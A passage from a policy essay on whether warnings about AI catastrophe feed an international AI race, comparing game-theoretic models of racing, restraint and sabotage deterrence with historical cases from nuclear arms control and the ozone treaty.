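If the United States finished the race anyway, a decisive advantage would require AI to improve too suddenly for any other state to respond. Its builders are also most likely to lose control of it during such a sudden improvement. If they kept control, a handful of people would command a system stronger than any army, including their own country's, which might end the democracy that the race was supposed to protect.

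Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, which they illustrate with payoffs of 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for mutual racing and 0 for restraint alone. (Their printed table fits this description only if the second number in each cell belongs to the row player.) With these payoffs, restraint is better if the chance that the rival holds back is above one in nine, and inspectors could provide that much confidence even if they missed a great deal.

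But the threshold is low because they place a high value on mutual restraint, and another of their examples shows how much still depends on beliefs about the rival. In that example, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. It considers both outcomes equally terrible, so it builds. If its advisers had put the chance of China building one at 5%, the United States would have decided not to build, by the same reasoning.

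*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calculates how bad a loss of control must look before a moratorium serves a state's own interest. In the model, two states each pause or race. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but if a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. A safe victory is worth 1, and a catastrophe costs both states C, which can be much larger than 1.

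Take two equally capable states in a race where the loser gets nothing and luck plays a small part. The formulas give these results:

- If C is below about 1.6, both states race whatever the other does.
- If C is between about 1.6 and 8.9, they face a trust dilemma.
- If C is above about 8.9, both pause whatever the other does.

A government that thinks extinction would be twice as bad as victory would be good would therefore already be in a trust dilemma. If losing safely is worth 0.3 instead of nothing, the two thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. Greater uncertainty about who would win also lowers them, because a sprint is then less likely to decide the race.

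There are several reasons to be cautious about this result. The 15% sets both the danger of racing and the speed a state gains from it, although these could differ a lot in practice. Roussel and colleagues also read expert statements, opinion polls and government actions since 2023 as signs that the perceived cost is rising, but the C that matters is the cost a few leaders perceive, which polls don't measure. The paper is a preprint that hasn't been peer reviewed, and two of its writers are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which published a call to prohibit superintelligence in 2025.

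Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) use no equations in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, but they treat the race frame as part of the problem. In a race, the United States could lose, provoke a war, or help to build an AI that nobody controls. War could start through miscalculation, since AI is much harder to count than missiles and both sides might expect to win. Rendall et al. are less sure than Katzke and Futerman that a rival would attack first, because leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and may be afraid to bomb a nuclear power's data centres. But they think a government might take the risk if it saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself.

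They judge that China does not yet appear to be racing to superintelligence, but that it may feel compelled to if the American story of a race takes hold. The fall from 0.7 to 0.6 would then happen in both governments at once.

Rendall and colleagues also propose a remedy that requires little trust. A state can publish its research on keeping AI under control, because it gains nothing if a rival loses control. Similarly, the United States told the Soviet Union during the Cold War about locks that hinder unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. This seems sensible, although the payoff table suggests a drawback. If safety research removed the shared disaster, the trust needed for restraint would rise from 50% back to 67%, because racing would be less frightening.

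### The case for a lead, and for sabotage

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the most prominent argument for racing in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024. Katzke and Futerman quote his claim that states with superintelligence "will wield complete dominance over those who don't". If he is right, each party to a treaty has an enormous incentive to break it. The treaty would be least stable when two states are nearly level, which is also when it matters most, because a few months of secret work might then give one of them permanent dominance.

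Aschenbrenner prefers a safe lead because "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver" (quoted in Rendall and colleagues). With a lead of two years rather than two weeks, a country could spend some of that time on safety and still finish first. It could also negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength.

His critics' models partly support him. In *Racing to the Precipice*, the leading team takes every precaution if its advantage is at least as large as the enmity between the teams. In the moratorium model, racing is most tempting when the rivals are nearly even, and a state far enough ahead may pause even though its rival will race and narrow the lead.

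Rendall and colleagues also object that the plan assumes China would neither attack during the race nor refuse the terms afterwards, and that an American government would actually use its lead to work on safety. They see little sign that the Trump administration intends to do so. Trying to widen the lead could also fail, because if the United States speeds up and China does the same, both states may reach advanced AI sooner with the gap unchanged.

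Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote the main alternative, *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. The three reject both a voluntary moratorium and a national crash programme. They expect a moratorium to fail because armies want the capabilities that would trigger a pause and each side would suspect the other of secret work. They expect a crash programme to fail because satellites would spot the site and China would act before the project finished.

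"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that states will deter each other by threatening sabotage, a situation it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. A state that saw a rival reaching for dominance could start with spying, then secretly degrade the training of the rival's model. It could go on to open cyberattacks on power and cooling, and as a last resort bomb the data centres. Since each state would expect this response, none would try for dominance. Rivals would need only a shared understanding of the situation, not a treaty.

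In the small game, sabotage reduces the payoff from racing alone. Suppose that payoff is 5, as in the prisoner's dilemma, and sabotage would cut it to 1. A chance of sabotage above one in four then makes mutual restraint more attractive than cheating. A state that can cripple a rival's project also has less to fear from holding back alone, which is an advantage over a treaty that relies on good faith.

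But a threat to attack a nuclear power's data centres is credible only if leaders believe that their country's survival is at stake. MAIM therefore relies on all the major powers accepting the claim of decisive advantage, which also makes racing attractive. It also relies on spies who can tell a bid for dominance from an ordinary large data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend inspections, agreed escalation steps and remote data centres to reduce the danger of a mistake. Rendall and colleagues point out that experts still disagree about whether cyberattacks would stop a project.

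### Where the models part

These writers mostly agree that an uncontrolled race is dangerous. They disagree about whether states can check each other's behaviour, how much the winner gains, and whether the chance of losing control would slow anyone down.

Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about verification because a superintelligence project would need huge data centres that stand out from ordinary AI use. Inspectors could examine these without learning much about the rest of a country's armed forces, which matters because states often refuse arms control when inspections would expose other secrets. The argument is weaker if better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, make huge data centres unnecessary. Hendrycks and colleagues also want inspections. They think a treaty without verification would be worthless, and they expect the threat of sabotage to make rivals accept inspections.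 The two groups disagree mainly about whether states will agree to inspections without a threat.

The case for racing and the warning that a race will cause a war both depend on how much the winner stands to gain. If AI improves gradually, other states can keep up or catch up, and coming second is tolerable. States then have less reason to race, but also less reason to bomb a rival's data centres, so that warning loses much of its force. Advisers who doubt that any state can gain a decisive advantage have a good reason to reject the race frame without mentioning extinction.

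The sharpest disagreement is about control. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that once a race is under way, the size of the disaster has no effect on the decision to deploy. Both states suffer the same disaster whoever causes it, so the loss cancels out when a state compares racing with restraint. In the row of the payoff table where any racing risks a disaster, a state that is certain its rival will race compares 1 for racing with −1 for restraint. The difference is 2, as in the original game, and it would still be 2 if the disaster were a hundred times worse. Tan also expects smaller accidents to leave the race unchanged, because the prize for winning remains.

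The same table shows that until a state is sure its rival is racing, a larger disaster reduces the trust it needs to hold back, so Tan's result doesn't refute the case for restraint. He contrasts it with a model of that earlier stage by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the RAND Corporation, in which safe development is stable if the harm from a misaligned AI exceeds the first mover's advantage. Together, the models suggest that warnings about losing control work best while officials still think the rival might hold back. An expert who warns of extinction may undermine that warning by also warning of a race.

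Tan's result also assumes that one state racing is as dangerous as two. If the danger comes mainly from haste, a state that pauses makes the world safer even while its rival races, and the losses no longer cancel. This happens in the moratorium model, because a pausing state still has some chance of winning safely. A high risk also rules out endless racing in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that real officials would act more like the states in Tan's model. They can imagine a government accepting a double-digit percentage chance of losing control rather than falling behind. By contrast, the physicist Arthur Compton set a limit of three in a million for the risk that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere.

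No model can establish which of these games governments are playing, or show that an adviser changed anybody's mind. The payoffs are assumptions, and changing one number can turn a trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma or the reverse. The moratorium model takes its risk of catastrophe from researchers' opinions, and Tan assumes that coming second is worth almost nothing. Most of the models also treat a state as one person with stable aims. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a president who faces an election within four years may prefer a visible lead now to a safer world later.

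## What nuclear scientists' warnings achieved

The history of nuclear weapons provides real cases to compare with the game models. From 1939 to the 1980s, physicists and strategists repeatedly warned governments about the bomb. Some feared that an enemy would get ahead, and others that the weapons would destroy both sides. Their warnings contributed to the first atomic bombs, a failed plan for international control, a missile build-up against an imaginary Soviet lead, and a treaty that lasted thirty years.

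### The letter to Roosevelt

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany, first tried to prevent a bomb by persuading other physicists to keep their work on nuclear fission secret. That effort had limited or ambiguous success at best, according to a study by Katja Grace that *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* summarises. In August 1939 he instead drafted a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt, which Albert Einstein signed. They explained that a chain reaction in uranium might soon make extremely powerful bombs possible, and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized. They asked only for a link between the government and the physicists, a supply of uranium, and help funding experiments.

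Einstein's 1939 letter to Roosevelt was an early use of the race frame. Alexander Sachs, an economist who knew Roosevelt, delivered it in person, and Roosevelt set up a small committee that moved slowly. The full programme, the Manhattan Project, began only in 1942, after British scientists had calculated that a bomb was feasible and the United States had entered the war. The letter therefore helped to start the programme but doesn't explain its size.

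Germany was not ahead. *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (Belfield and Ruhl, Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022) recounts that Hitler decided against a crash programme in June 1942. His advisers thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and the arms industry needed the materials and workers. The Americans were just starting their own crash programme at the time.

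By the end of 1944, an Allied intelligence mission in Europe had found documents showing that the Germans were nowhere near a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project, but almost everyone else stayed. By then the project had a huge workforce and a new purpose, the war against Japan. The first bomb test took place in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered.

Belfield and Ruhl think the scientists were right, given how little they knew, to call in 1942 for a sprint to build nuclear weapons. But the pair think better intelligence could have delayed nuclear weapons, including the Soviet ones, which relied on stolen American secrets. They report that Einstein and Szilard later called their involvement the greatest mistake of their lives.

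The two men had warned of a Nazi monopoly on the bomb. That never happened, but not because of the Manhattan Project, so by that standard the warning neither helped nor backfired. The more avoidable mistake came in 1944, when the reason for the programme disappeared and nobody in government was responsible for reconsidering it. People who now call for an AI Manhattan Project rarely mention this mistake.

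### The campaign of fear

In June 1945, a committee at the project's Chicago laboratory, chaired by the physicist James Franck and including Szilard, sent the government a report on what might happen after the war. The Franck Report argued that the United States could not keep its monopoly for long and that only an international agreement could prevent an arms race. It also argued that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust such an agreement needed, and proposed first demonstrating the bomb to foreign observers in a desert or on a barren island.

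The government also consulted a panel of four higher-ranking physicists, including Robert Oppenheimer, the head of the Los Alamos laboratory. The panel replied that it could not think of a demonstration likely to end the war. Officials who had already planned to use the bomb now had expert support, and in August they used it on Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

The scientists then took their case to the public. In November 1945, veterans of the Manhattan Project founded what is now the Federation of American Scientists. Many campaigners used fear because they believed that people would give up national control of the bomb only if they understood the alternative. The chemist Harold Urey told readers of *Collier's* magazine that he was writing to frighten them. A bestselling essay collection, *One World or None* (1946), described what a single bomb would do to New York.

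The campaign had one clear success at home. The War Department supported a bill that could have given military officers a large role in running atomic energy. The scientists lobbied against it, and in 1946 Congress instead created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission. The commission had binding powers, but it went on to build thousands of warheads.

The scientists came closer to international control, their main aim, than might have seemed possible. In March 1946, a State Department committee under Dean Acheson and a board of consultants under David Lilienthal produced a plan, and Oppenheimer shaped much of it. An international authority would own the world's uranium mines and every plant that could make material for a bomb. This would make cheating easier to detect, because any nation that ran such a plant would be breaking the rules, and inspectors would not have to judge whether its purpose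 was peaceful.

Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Harry Truman chose to present the plan to the United Nations, made it tougher by adding punishments that no state could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were in place. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and the negotiations failed.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* reports several explanations for the plan's failure. Zaidi and Dafoe, who studied the period in detail, blame growing Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, too much secrecy and American domestic politics. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. These accounts do not rule out that a fairer offer would have succeeded.

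The rival explanation is that Joseph Stalin would have rejected any offer. He had ordered an all-out bomb programme in August 1945, and his spies had supplied detailed information from Los Alamos. He also ran a closed police state, so he was unlikely to let foreigners own mines and factories on Soviet soil. If this is right, a better campaign by the scientists could not have saved the plan, and Baruch's amendments did not ruin it.

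The historian Paul Boyer criticized the scientists on different grounds in *By the Bomb's Early Light* (1985), arguing that they had frightened Americans without being able to control how the public responded. Once international control had failed and the Soviet Union looked like an enemy, frightened people had good reason to want a bigger American arsenal. The campaign had prepared them to accept nuclear superiority, the opposite of what the scientists wanted.

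Boyer's argument is compatible with the one about Stalin. Even if Soviet policy made a treaty impossible, the fear raised by the scientists' campaign may still have made the arms race more popular.

The evidence for this backfire is suggestive. The magazines, sermons, opinion polls and radio programmes Boyer drew on show that Americans were afraid in 1946 and supported nuclear strength a few years later. But the Soviet blockade of Berlin and the first Soviet atomic test, in 1949, would probably have pushed opinion the same way even if Urey had written nothing.

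### The missile gap

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, showing that it had rockets powerful enough to reach America. A month later, President Dwight Eisenhower received a secret report from a committee of outside experts that Rowan Gaither had chaired. They warned that Soviet missiles might be able to destroy American bombers on the ground by 1959, and they recommended many more missiles and a national programme of fallout shelters. Their conclusions soon leaked to the press.

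Eisenhower rejected most of this advice. American spy planes had found no sign of a large Soviet missile force, but he could not discuss the secret flights in public. Military officials, the arms industry and prominent Democratic senators accused him of letting the country fall behind, according to Defense One (2021). John F. Kennedy then came to office promising to close the "missile gap" (*Don't Mind the Missile Gap*, The National Interest).

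The missile gap favoured the United States. Belfield and Ruhl quote Daniel Ellsberg, who had worked on nuclear war plans at the RAND Corporation, a research institute close to the Air Force. Ellsberg revealed that intelligence analysts had counted four Soviet intercontinental missiles in a 1961 estimate, all at one site, against about forty American ones. Photographs from the first spy satellites had allowed them to count with confidence. The Army and Navy had doubted the gap all along, but officials sidelined them and kept the real numbers secret for years.

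The build-up continued after the gap had disappeared. *What History Can Teach* (Cameron, 2020) reports that when an agreement froze the two forces in 1972, the United States had 1,056 land-based launchers and the Soviet Union had 1,618. The Soviet missile lead that the missile-gap experts had warned of did not exist in 1961, but it did by 1972.

This looks like a backfire by the experts' own standard, though that is hard to prove because both countries had other reasons to build missiles. The Soviet Union, for example, had been humiliated in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. On the American side, Cameron explains that nuclear superiority reassured West Germany, which might otherwise have wanted its own bomb. Belfield and Ruhl make the narrower claim that the sprint brought intercontinental missiles into service sooner, and that these weapons leave a president only minutes to respond to a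 warning of attack.

### The treaty against missile defence

Jerome Wiesner, the staff director of the Gaither study, instead concluded from its findings that no defence could protect Americans in a nuclear war as long as the Soviet Union tried to match American efforts. He became one of the experts who developed the modern theory of arms control in the late 1950s, the group at the centre of Adler's *The emergence of cooperation* (1992).

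The scientists' most surprising claim was that missile defences could make both countries less safe. If one side built a shield, the other's cheapest response would be to build enough warheads to overwhelm it. A shield would also make a crisis more dangerous. It would work best against the weakened retaliation of an enemy that had already been hit, so each side would have a reason to strike first.

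These experts had excellent access to government. Wiesner became Kennedy's science adviser, and others held posts in the Pentagon, the White House and the new arms control agency. Most military leaders found the theory odd because it seemed to imply that they should not defend American cities. But by the time Congress debated missile defence in 1969, the theory's supporters had won over most of their colleagues. The nuclear strategist Herman Kahn, who favoured missile defence, complained that about 90% of the scientists who normally spoke on defence policy opposed it.

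A treaty also needed Soviet agreement. Scientists from both sides had been meeting at the Pugwash Conferences since 1957, and in 1964 American scientists used such contacts to propose a treaty limiting missile defences. According to von Hippel's *Arms Control Physics*, two senior Soviet physicists, Lev Artsimovich and Mikhail Millionshchikov, then helped persuade their government to agree.

In *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*, Rani tests this story step by step, relying largely on research by the political scientist Matthew Evangelista. The Americans already had the idea when they arrived, but the meetings did change minds. The head of the Soviet delegation was deeply sceptical in January 1964, but became more sympathetic later that year after further informal talks. Reading American journals alone probably would not have changed his mind, because they discussed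 the issue in terms of American interests.

The evidence is weakest for the last step, from Soviet scientists to Soviet leaders. The scientists knew people close to Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, but there is little direct evidence of what they told him. Rani considers two explanations about equally likely. Soviet leaders may have believed missile defence could work and given it up because scientists convinced them it was dangerous, or they may have decided it would never work and traded away something worthless.

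In a 1972 draft memorandum to the Soviet Academy of Sciences, Millionshchikov credited Pugwash proposals with contributing to six agreements, but he was not a neutral judge. *Pugwash literature review* (Rubinson, 2019) notes that the meetings were private, which makes such claims hard to check.

Cameron gives the experts little credit in explaining why the United States signed. The Vietnam War had turned many Americans against military spending, and in August 1969 Richard Nixon's missile defence programme survived in the Senate by one vote. Nixon could not expect Congress to pay for many new weapons, and he needed a diplomatic success before the 1972 election. He privately doubted that the agreements were good for the United States but defended them in public with the arms controllers' arguments. Adler acknowledges that Soviet leaders also had ordinary reasons to sign, including fear of American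 technology and a wish to save money.

Even on this account, the experts mattered. Nixon and Brezhnev both wanted an agreement, but they still had to decide what to limit. Missile defence would have been a strange choice without the experts' theory, because governments don't normally agree to leave their own citizens exposed. This fits Kingdon's account of policy windows, since the experts had spent more than a decade preparing a proposal by the time politicians suddenly wanted one. It also helped that people could support the treaty for different reasons. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, shows that supporters used the treaty to pursue disarmament, stability and American advantage at the same time.

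The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited each country to two defensive sites, later reduced to one, and lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. It easily passes the tests of attention and binding rules, but it did less to reduce the danger itself. The companion agreement on offensive weapons limited launchers but not the warheads on each missile, and the administration expected to have about 3,200 warheads on multiple-warhead missiles by 1977. Thomas Schelling, a founder of arms control theory, complained in 1985 that negotiators had argued about numbers while the most dangerous technology advanced.

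### Nuclear winter against Star Wars

Two groups of scientists competed for influence in the 1980s. Edward Teller, who had helped develop the hydrogen bomb, had wanted missile defences for decades and had access to President Ronald Reagan. He promoted an X-ray laser that would draw power from a nuclear explosion in space and destroy Soviet missiles in flight. In March 1983 Reagan announced a research programme to make nuclear missiles obsolete. It became the Strategic Defense Initiative, which critics called Star Wars.

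Others besides Teller influenced the speech, and Reagan had disliked relying on the threat of retaliation for years. But Teller gave him a technical promise he already wanted to hear. Roy Woodruff, who ran weapons research at the laboratory developing the laser, protested that Teller was exaggerating its progress. The laser never became a weapon, and the programme spent billions of dollars without producing the shield Reagan had described.

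Later in 1983, the astronomer Carl Sagan and four colleagues published calculations of what would happen if nuclear attacks set cities on fire. They found that the smoke could block enough sunlight to freeze land far from any target, which they called nuclear winter. This was a very pure example of the humanity frame, because a country that launched a successful attack might starve even if nobody fired back. Sagan proposed reducing the world's arsenals below the number of warheads that could cause such a winter. Soviet scientists reached similar conclusions from their own calculations and appeared with the Americans in public.

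Sagan had hoped that the nuclear winter finding would make large arsenals look absurd. In 1985 the Pentagon accepted that nuclear winter might be possible, but decided that it supported existing policy. Officials reasoned that if nuclear war was even worse than people had thought, preventing it was even more important, which justified strong deterrent forces and missile defence.

The science also became less certain. In 1986, climate researchers using a more detailed model found much milder cooling, and press interest faded. More recent models have again produced severe cooling, but scientists still disagree about how much smoke would rise high enough to cause it. Sagan had described the results in a Sunday magazine before the full paper appeared in a scientific journal, so critics could portray him as more of a campaigner than a scientist.

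Nuclear winter may have had more influence in Moscow. Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, said years later that it had encouraged him to act, and in 1987 he and Reagan signed a treaty eliminating a whole class of missiles. But a failing economy gave him another reason to act, and politicians tend to remember their motives as nobler than they were. In the US, Cameron credits mass protest against nuclear weapons with some of Reagan's move towards negotiation, and that protest began before anyone had heard of nuclear winter. Some observers give Reagan nearly all the credit for ending the Cold War and think activists achieved almost nothing, but Evangelista disputes this view in *Unarmed Forces*.

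### What differed between the episodes

| Episode | Access to leaders | Specific proposal | Contact with the other side | Could anyone check? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter to Roosevelt | Good, through a go-between | Uranium, funds, a link to physicists | None | Hardly, until late 1944 | A programme that outlived its reason |
| Campaign for international control | Poor in 1945, better in 1946 | International ownership of mines and plants | Very little | Only with inspectors on Soviet soil | Civilian control at home, no treaty |
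| Missile gap | Strong | Missiles and shelters | No use of it | Yes, once satellites flew | A build-up that continued after the correction |
| Limits on missile defence | Strong in Washington, plausible in Moscow | Few defensive sites | Years of meetings | Yes, by satellite | A treaty that lasted thirty years |
| Nuclear winter | Poor in Washington, better in Moscow | Arsenals below a threshold | Joint public work | Warheads partly, the climate effect no | Little visible change in American policy |

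Access gave warnings more influence but did not make them more accurate. The Gaither report and Teller both reached a president, and both were badly wrong about something important. Vagueness does not explain why the campaigners of 1946 failed, since the plan for international ownership was far more detailed than the request in Einstein's letter.

Contact with the Soviet side seems more important. It gave the American arms controllers a way to persuade the people who would have to agree, and let Soviet scientists question the theory before their government had to respond. If American and Soviet experts had met regularly in 1957, they might also have cast doubt on the missile gap, although the Soviets could not have revealed military secrets.

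Satellite verification helped by correcting the count of Soviet missiles and, later, by letting each side check that the other was not building a national missile defence. But a correction does little good if it arrives after a government has committed itself. In both 1944 and 1961, intelligence showed that the original fear was wrong, but the build-up continued.

The race warnings were also easier to act on, regardless of the skill of the people who gave them. Roosevelt could fund a bomb programme and Kennedy could order missiles without asking anyone abroad, while an international authority or a treaty needed a rival's consent. Experts using the humanity frame therefore had a much harder task, so their failures are weaker evidence that they chose the wrong words.

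The balance of power may have mattered as much as any of this. In 1946 only the United States had the bomb, so a freeze would have favoured it. By 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union were roughly equal. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* reviews work by Boudreaux and colleagues, who make a similar argument about the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. They think the treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and shared an interest in keeping other countries from getting nuclear weapons.

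Five episodes are too few to separate these causes, especially since the missile defence treaty is famous partly because it succeeded. Rani chose it because of that success, to see how much unofficial talks could achieve at their best. Wider comparisons, such as Nathan Sears's study of ten cases, are a better guide to how often warnings about threats to humanity succeed.

### Where the comparison with AI is weak

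Sophia Hatz's *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The researchers it covers mostly agree that AI competition as a whole is not an arms race, because AI, unlike a nuclear warhead, has uses throughout the economy. A government that limits warheads gives up little else, but one that limits AI may also give up medicines, profits and tax revenue, which makes restraint a greater sacrifice than it was in 1972.

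Verification is also harder for AI than for nuclear weapons, because satellites can photograph missile silos but not model weights. Some of the reviewed papers suggest counting advanced chips instead, much as nuclear inspectors track uranium. Baker argues that this could make verification no harder than problems nuclear inspectors have already solved. Sastry and colleagues are more cautious, because chips give off no radiation and a stolen model can spread without the chips that trained it.

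False alarms may be more common as a result. Belfield and Ruhl cite the engineer Missy Cummings, who warns that a country can easily fake progress in AI, and that others may then spend heavily trying to match it. Belief in the missile gap lasted about four years, until satellites disproved it. Nobody has an equivalent way to measure how close a rival is to superintelligence.

Private companies also build the most advanced AI, whereas governments ran the bomb programmes from early on. Szilard needed Einstein's fame to get a hearing, but he owned no shares in a uranium company. Today some of the people who warn presidents about AI also sell it, so officials have more reason to question their motives.

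The largest difference may be that AI experts still disagree about what the danger is, whereas after Hiroshima nobody could doubt that the bomb worked, so scientists argued mainly about what to do. Warnings about AI extinction are more like the warnings about nuclear winter than like the Franck Report, in that they rest on predictions nobody can safely test.

Hatz argues that the analogy is still useful despite such differences. Scholars can borrow ideas such as deterrence, learn from failures such as the Baruch Plan, and point out that serious people once proposed giving an international body control of the world's most powerful technology. Her point is reasonable, but these uses widen the range of options more than they help predict which warning will succeed. Toby Ord draws a more specific lesson from the Soviet spies who got through security at Los Alamos. He concludes that AI developers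 should not postpone safety research until just before they build a dangerous system, because rivals who have learned their ideas would be close behind and leave them little time.

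## What ozone, biological weapons and other cases show

The nuclear cases can't show whether warnings about threats to humankind usually fail, or fail mainly when the threat is a weapon that states want. Nathan Sears, a political scientist, compared ten such warnings in his doctoral dissertation, *Great Power Rivalry and Macrosecuritization Failure*. He defended it at the University of Toronto in October 2022, according to Lecavalier and Stiles (2023), and died the following March, before he could turn it into a book.

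### Sears's ten cases

Sears studied why states so often fail to act on dangers that could end civilisation. Each of his cases is an attempt to get a danger treated as a security threat to all humanity, which is known as macrosecuritization. Four were full or partial successes: the spread of nuclear weapons, biological weapons, the ozone hole and nuclear winter. The failures were international control of atomic energy in the 1940s, the prohibition of nuclear weapons, global warming, the later campaign over a climate emergency, biodiversity loss and AI.

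He argues that in each case the humanity frame competes with a national-security frame, in which the nation needs more power than its rivals. States act when the great powers agree on the humanity frame, and fail to act when rivalry leads those powers to prefer the national-security frame. Three conditions affect which frame they adopt: how stable the balance of power is, how strong the domestic groups on each side are, and what leaders personally believe about the threat.

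Ten cases are few for a theory with this many parts, and they aren't independent. Four concern nuclear weapons and two concern the climate, so they cover only six subjects. Sears studied three cases in detail (atomic energy, biological weapons and AI), and he counted only biological weapons as a success. His verdict on AI predates the 2023 extinction statement.

The definition of failure raises a different problem. Sears says macrosecuritization fails when a credible speaker warns of a threat to humanity and offers a way to survive it, but states do not respond in a way "sufficient to reduce or neutralize the danger". Failure therefore leaves people in danger by definition, but showing that national-security language causes the failure requires evidence. This matters because other writers rely on the study. Deogin (2024), in *Against Aschenbrenner*, uses it to argue that Leopold Aschenbrenner's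 case for racing makes the dangerous world it describes more likely, which depends on the causal claim.

Great-power consensus also overlaps heavily with the outcome it is meant to explain, because powerful states that agree a danger requires extraordinary action have already done most of what counts as success. A fair test would measure their relations beforehand, and that test does not clearly favour Sears. The United States and the Soviet Union were rivals when they backed treaties on nuclear proliferation in 1968, biological weapons in 1972 and the ozone layer in 1987. Great-power rivalry was unusually weak in the 1990s, yet climate policy stalled. In 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against any climate treaty that exempted developing countries from limits. Sears could reply that rivalry over the particular issue is what counts, but the test would then have to measure that rivalry without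 looking at the result.

In *Nathan Sears* (2023), a tribute to his colleague, Haydn Belfield questions how cases were chosen and scored. He doubts that the biological weapons treaty was a success, since the Soviet Union cheated on a huge scale, and suggests the limits on missile defence as a better example of great powers cooperating. Those limits rested on a theory of deterrence, so a study that collects only warnings about threats to humanity will miss agreements of this kind and may make such warnings look more necessary than they are.

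### Time, lock-in and self-interest

Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, look for the cause in ideas about time. States act as though history will continue indefinitely, and the system of sovereign states depends on that assumption. Anyone who says that humanity's time may run out therefore challenges the system, usually without meaning to. Officials protect the system by "eternalizing" the danger, interpreting it as something people can live with forever. Uchaev and Kvartalnov trace this habit through the talks on atomic energy in the 1940s and on climate between 1987 and 1992.

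Uchaev and Kvartalnov's theory explains the climate talks better than Sears's does, because it does not depend on there being a hostile rival. It has more trouble explaining success. Both of their cases are failures, so they can't show that officials thought differently about time when protecting the ozone layer. A simpler reading is that officials learn to live with dangers that are expensive to remove. The two studies also disagree about whether any attempt to macrosecuritize nuclear weapons has succeeded. Uchaev and Kvartalnov hold that none has, while Sears counts two of his four nuclear cases as at least partial successes.

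*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in*, a 2026 article in the *European Journal of International Relations*, builds on Sears but gives more weight to timing. When the atomic bomb was new, leaders disagreed about whether it threatened everyone. By the time most of them recognised the danger, armies and alliances depended on the weapon. The bomb's apparent benefits are immediate, while much of the risk falls on later generations. In any one year a nuclear war seems unlikely, so each government can leave the problem to the next. A summary posted by the author, *my new article on how x risky technology gets locked in*, suggests that governments may be similarly tempted to delay action on AI if each step brings large benefits and nobody knows which one will be fatal.

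Florian Rabitz, a political scientist at Vilnius University, reaches a similar conclusion without using a theory of security language. Uncertainty and unequal capabilities make it hard for states to regulate a new technology together. These obstacles shrink over time, but society comes to depend on the technology, which makes strict rules harder to adopt. On this view, experts can warn too early as well as too late.

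States may also find a dangerous technology reassuring. In *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security*, Lewis-Jones describes reliance on nuclear weapons as a dangerous routine that gives states a sense of security. He proposes a "common security" arrangement between the great powers as one way out. Hobson and Corry ask whether national security is obsolete for such dangers or whether scholars only wish it were. If it is not obsolete, experts who warn of a danger to humanity may have to give each government a selfish reason to cooperate.

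### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which would destroy ozone. Ozone blocks ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, but other uses grew. In the Vienna Convention of 1985, governments promised to cooperate on the ozone layer but set no limits on CFCs.

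Peter Haas studied what happened next in *Banning Chlorofluorocarbons* (1992), and the case became one of the best-known examples of an epistemic community. Atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials shared a theory of the damage and wanted to cut CFCs. Governments accepted their assessments as a common account of the science. Members or allies of the community inside the UN Environment Programme, the US Environmental Protection Agency and the State Department helped turn the science into a demand for deep cuts. In Haas's account, the community's most important achievement was to influence the US government and DuPont, the largest producer, because this changed the calculations of every other government and firm.

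In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Differences between countries fit Haas's theory fairly well. Britain and France, whose governments worked closely with their own CFC producers, resisted deep cuts longer than the United States.

The ozone hole is the obvious rival explanation, but Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, recalls in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that the delegates deliberately left it out of their discussions. Scientists of the British Antarctic Survey had reported in May 1985 that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by more than a third, and NASA satellite data confirmed a loss over a vast area. The news alarmed the public, but nobody had yet shown that CFCs were the cause, and some scientists suspected winds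 or solar activity. Research aircraft collected the most persuasive evidence over Antarctica in August and September 1987, and NASA published the first results two weeks after the signing.

The first cuts therefore rested largely on a prediction that governments accepted from experts, although delegates who followed the news must have been aware of the ozone hole. Measurements explain more of what followed. In March 1988 an international panel reported ozone losses over the Northern Hemisphere, and within weeks DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. In 1990 governments agreed to end CFC production.

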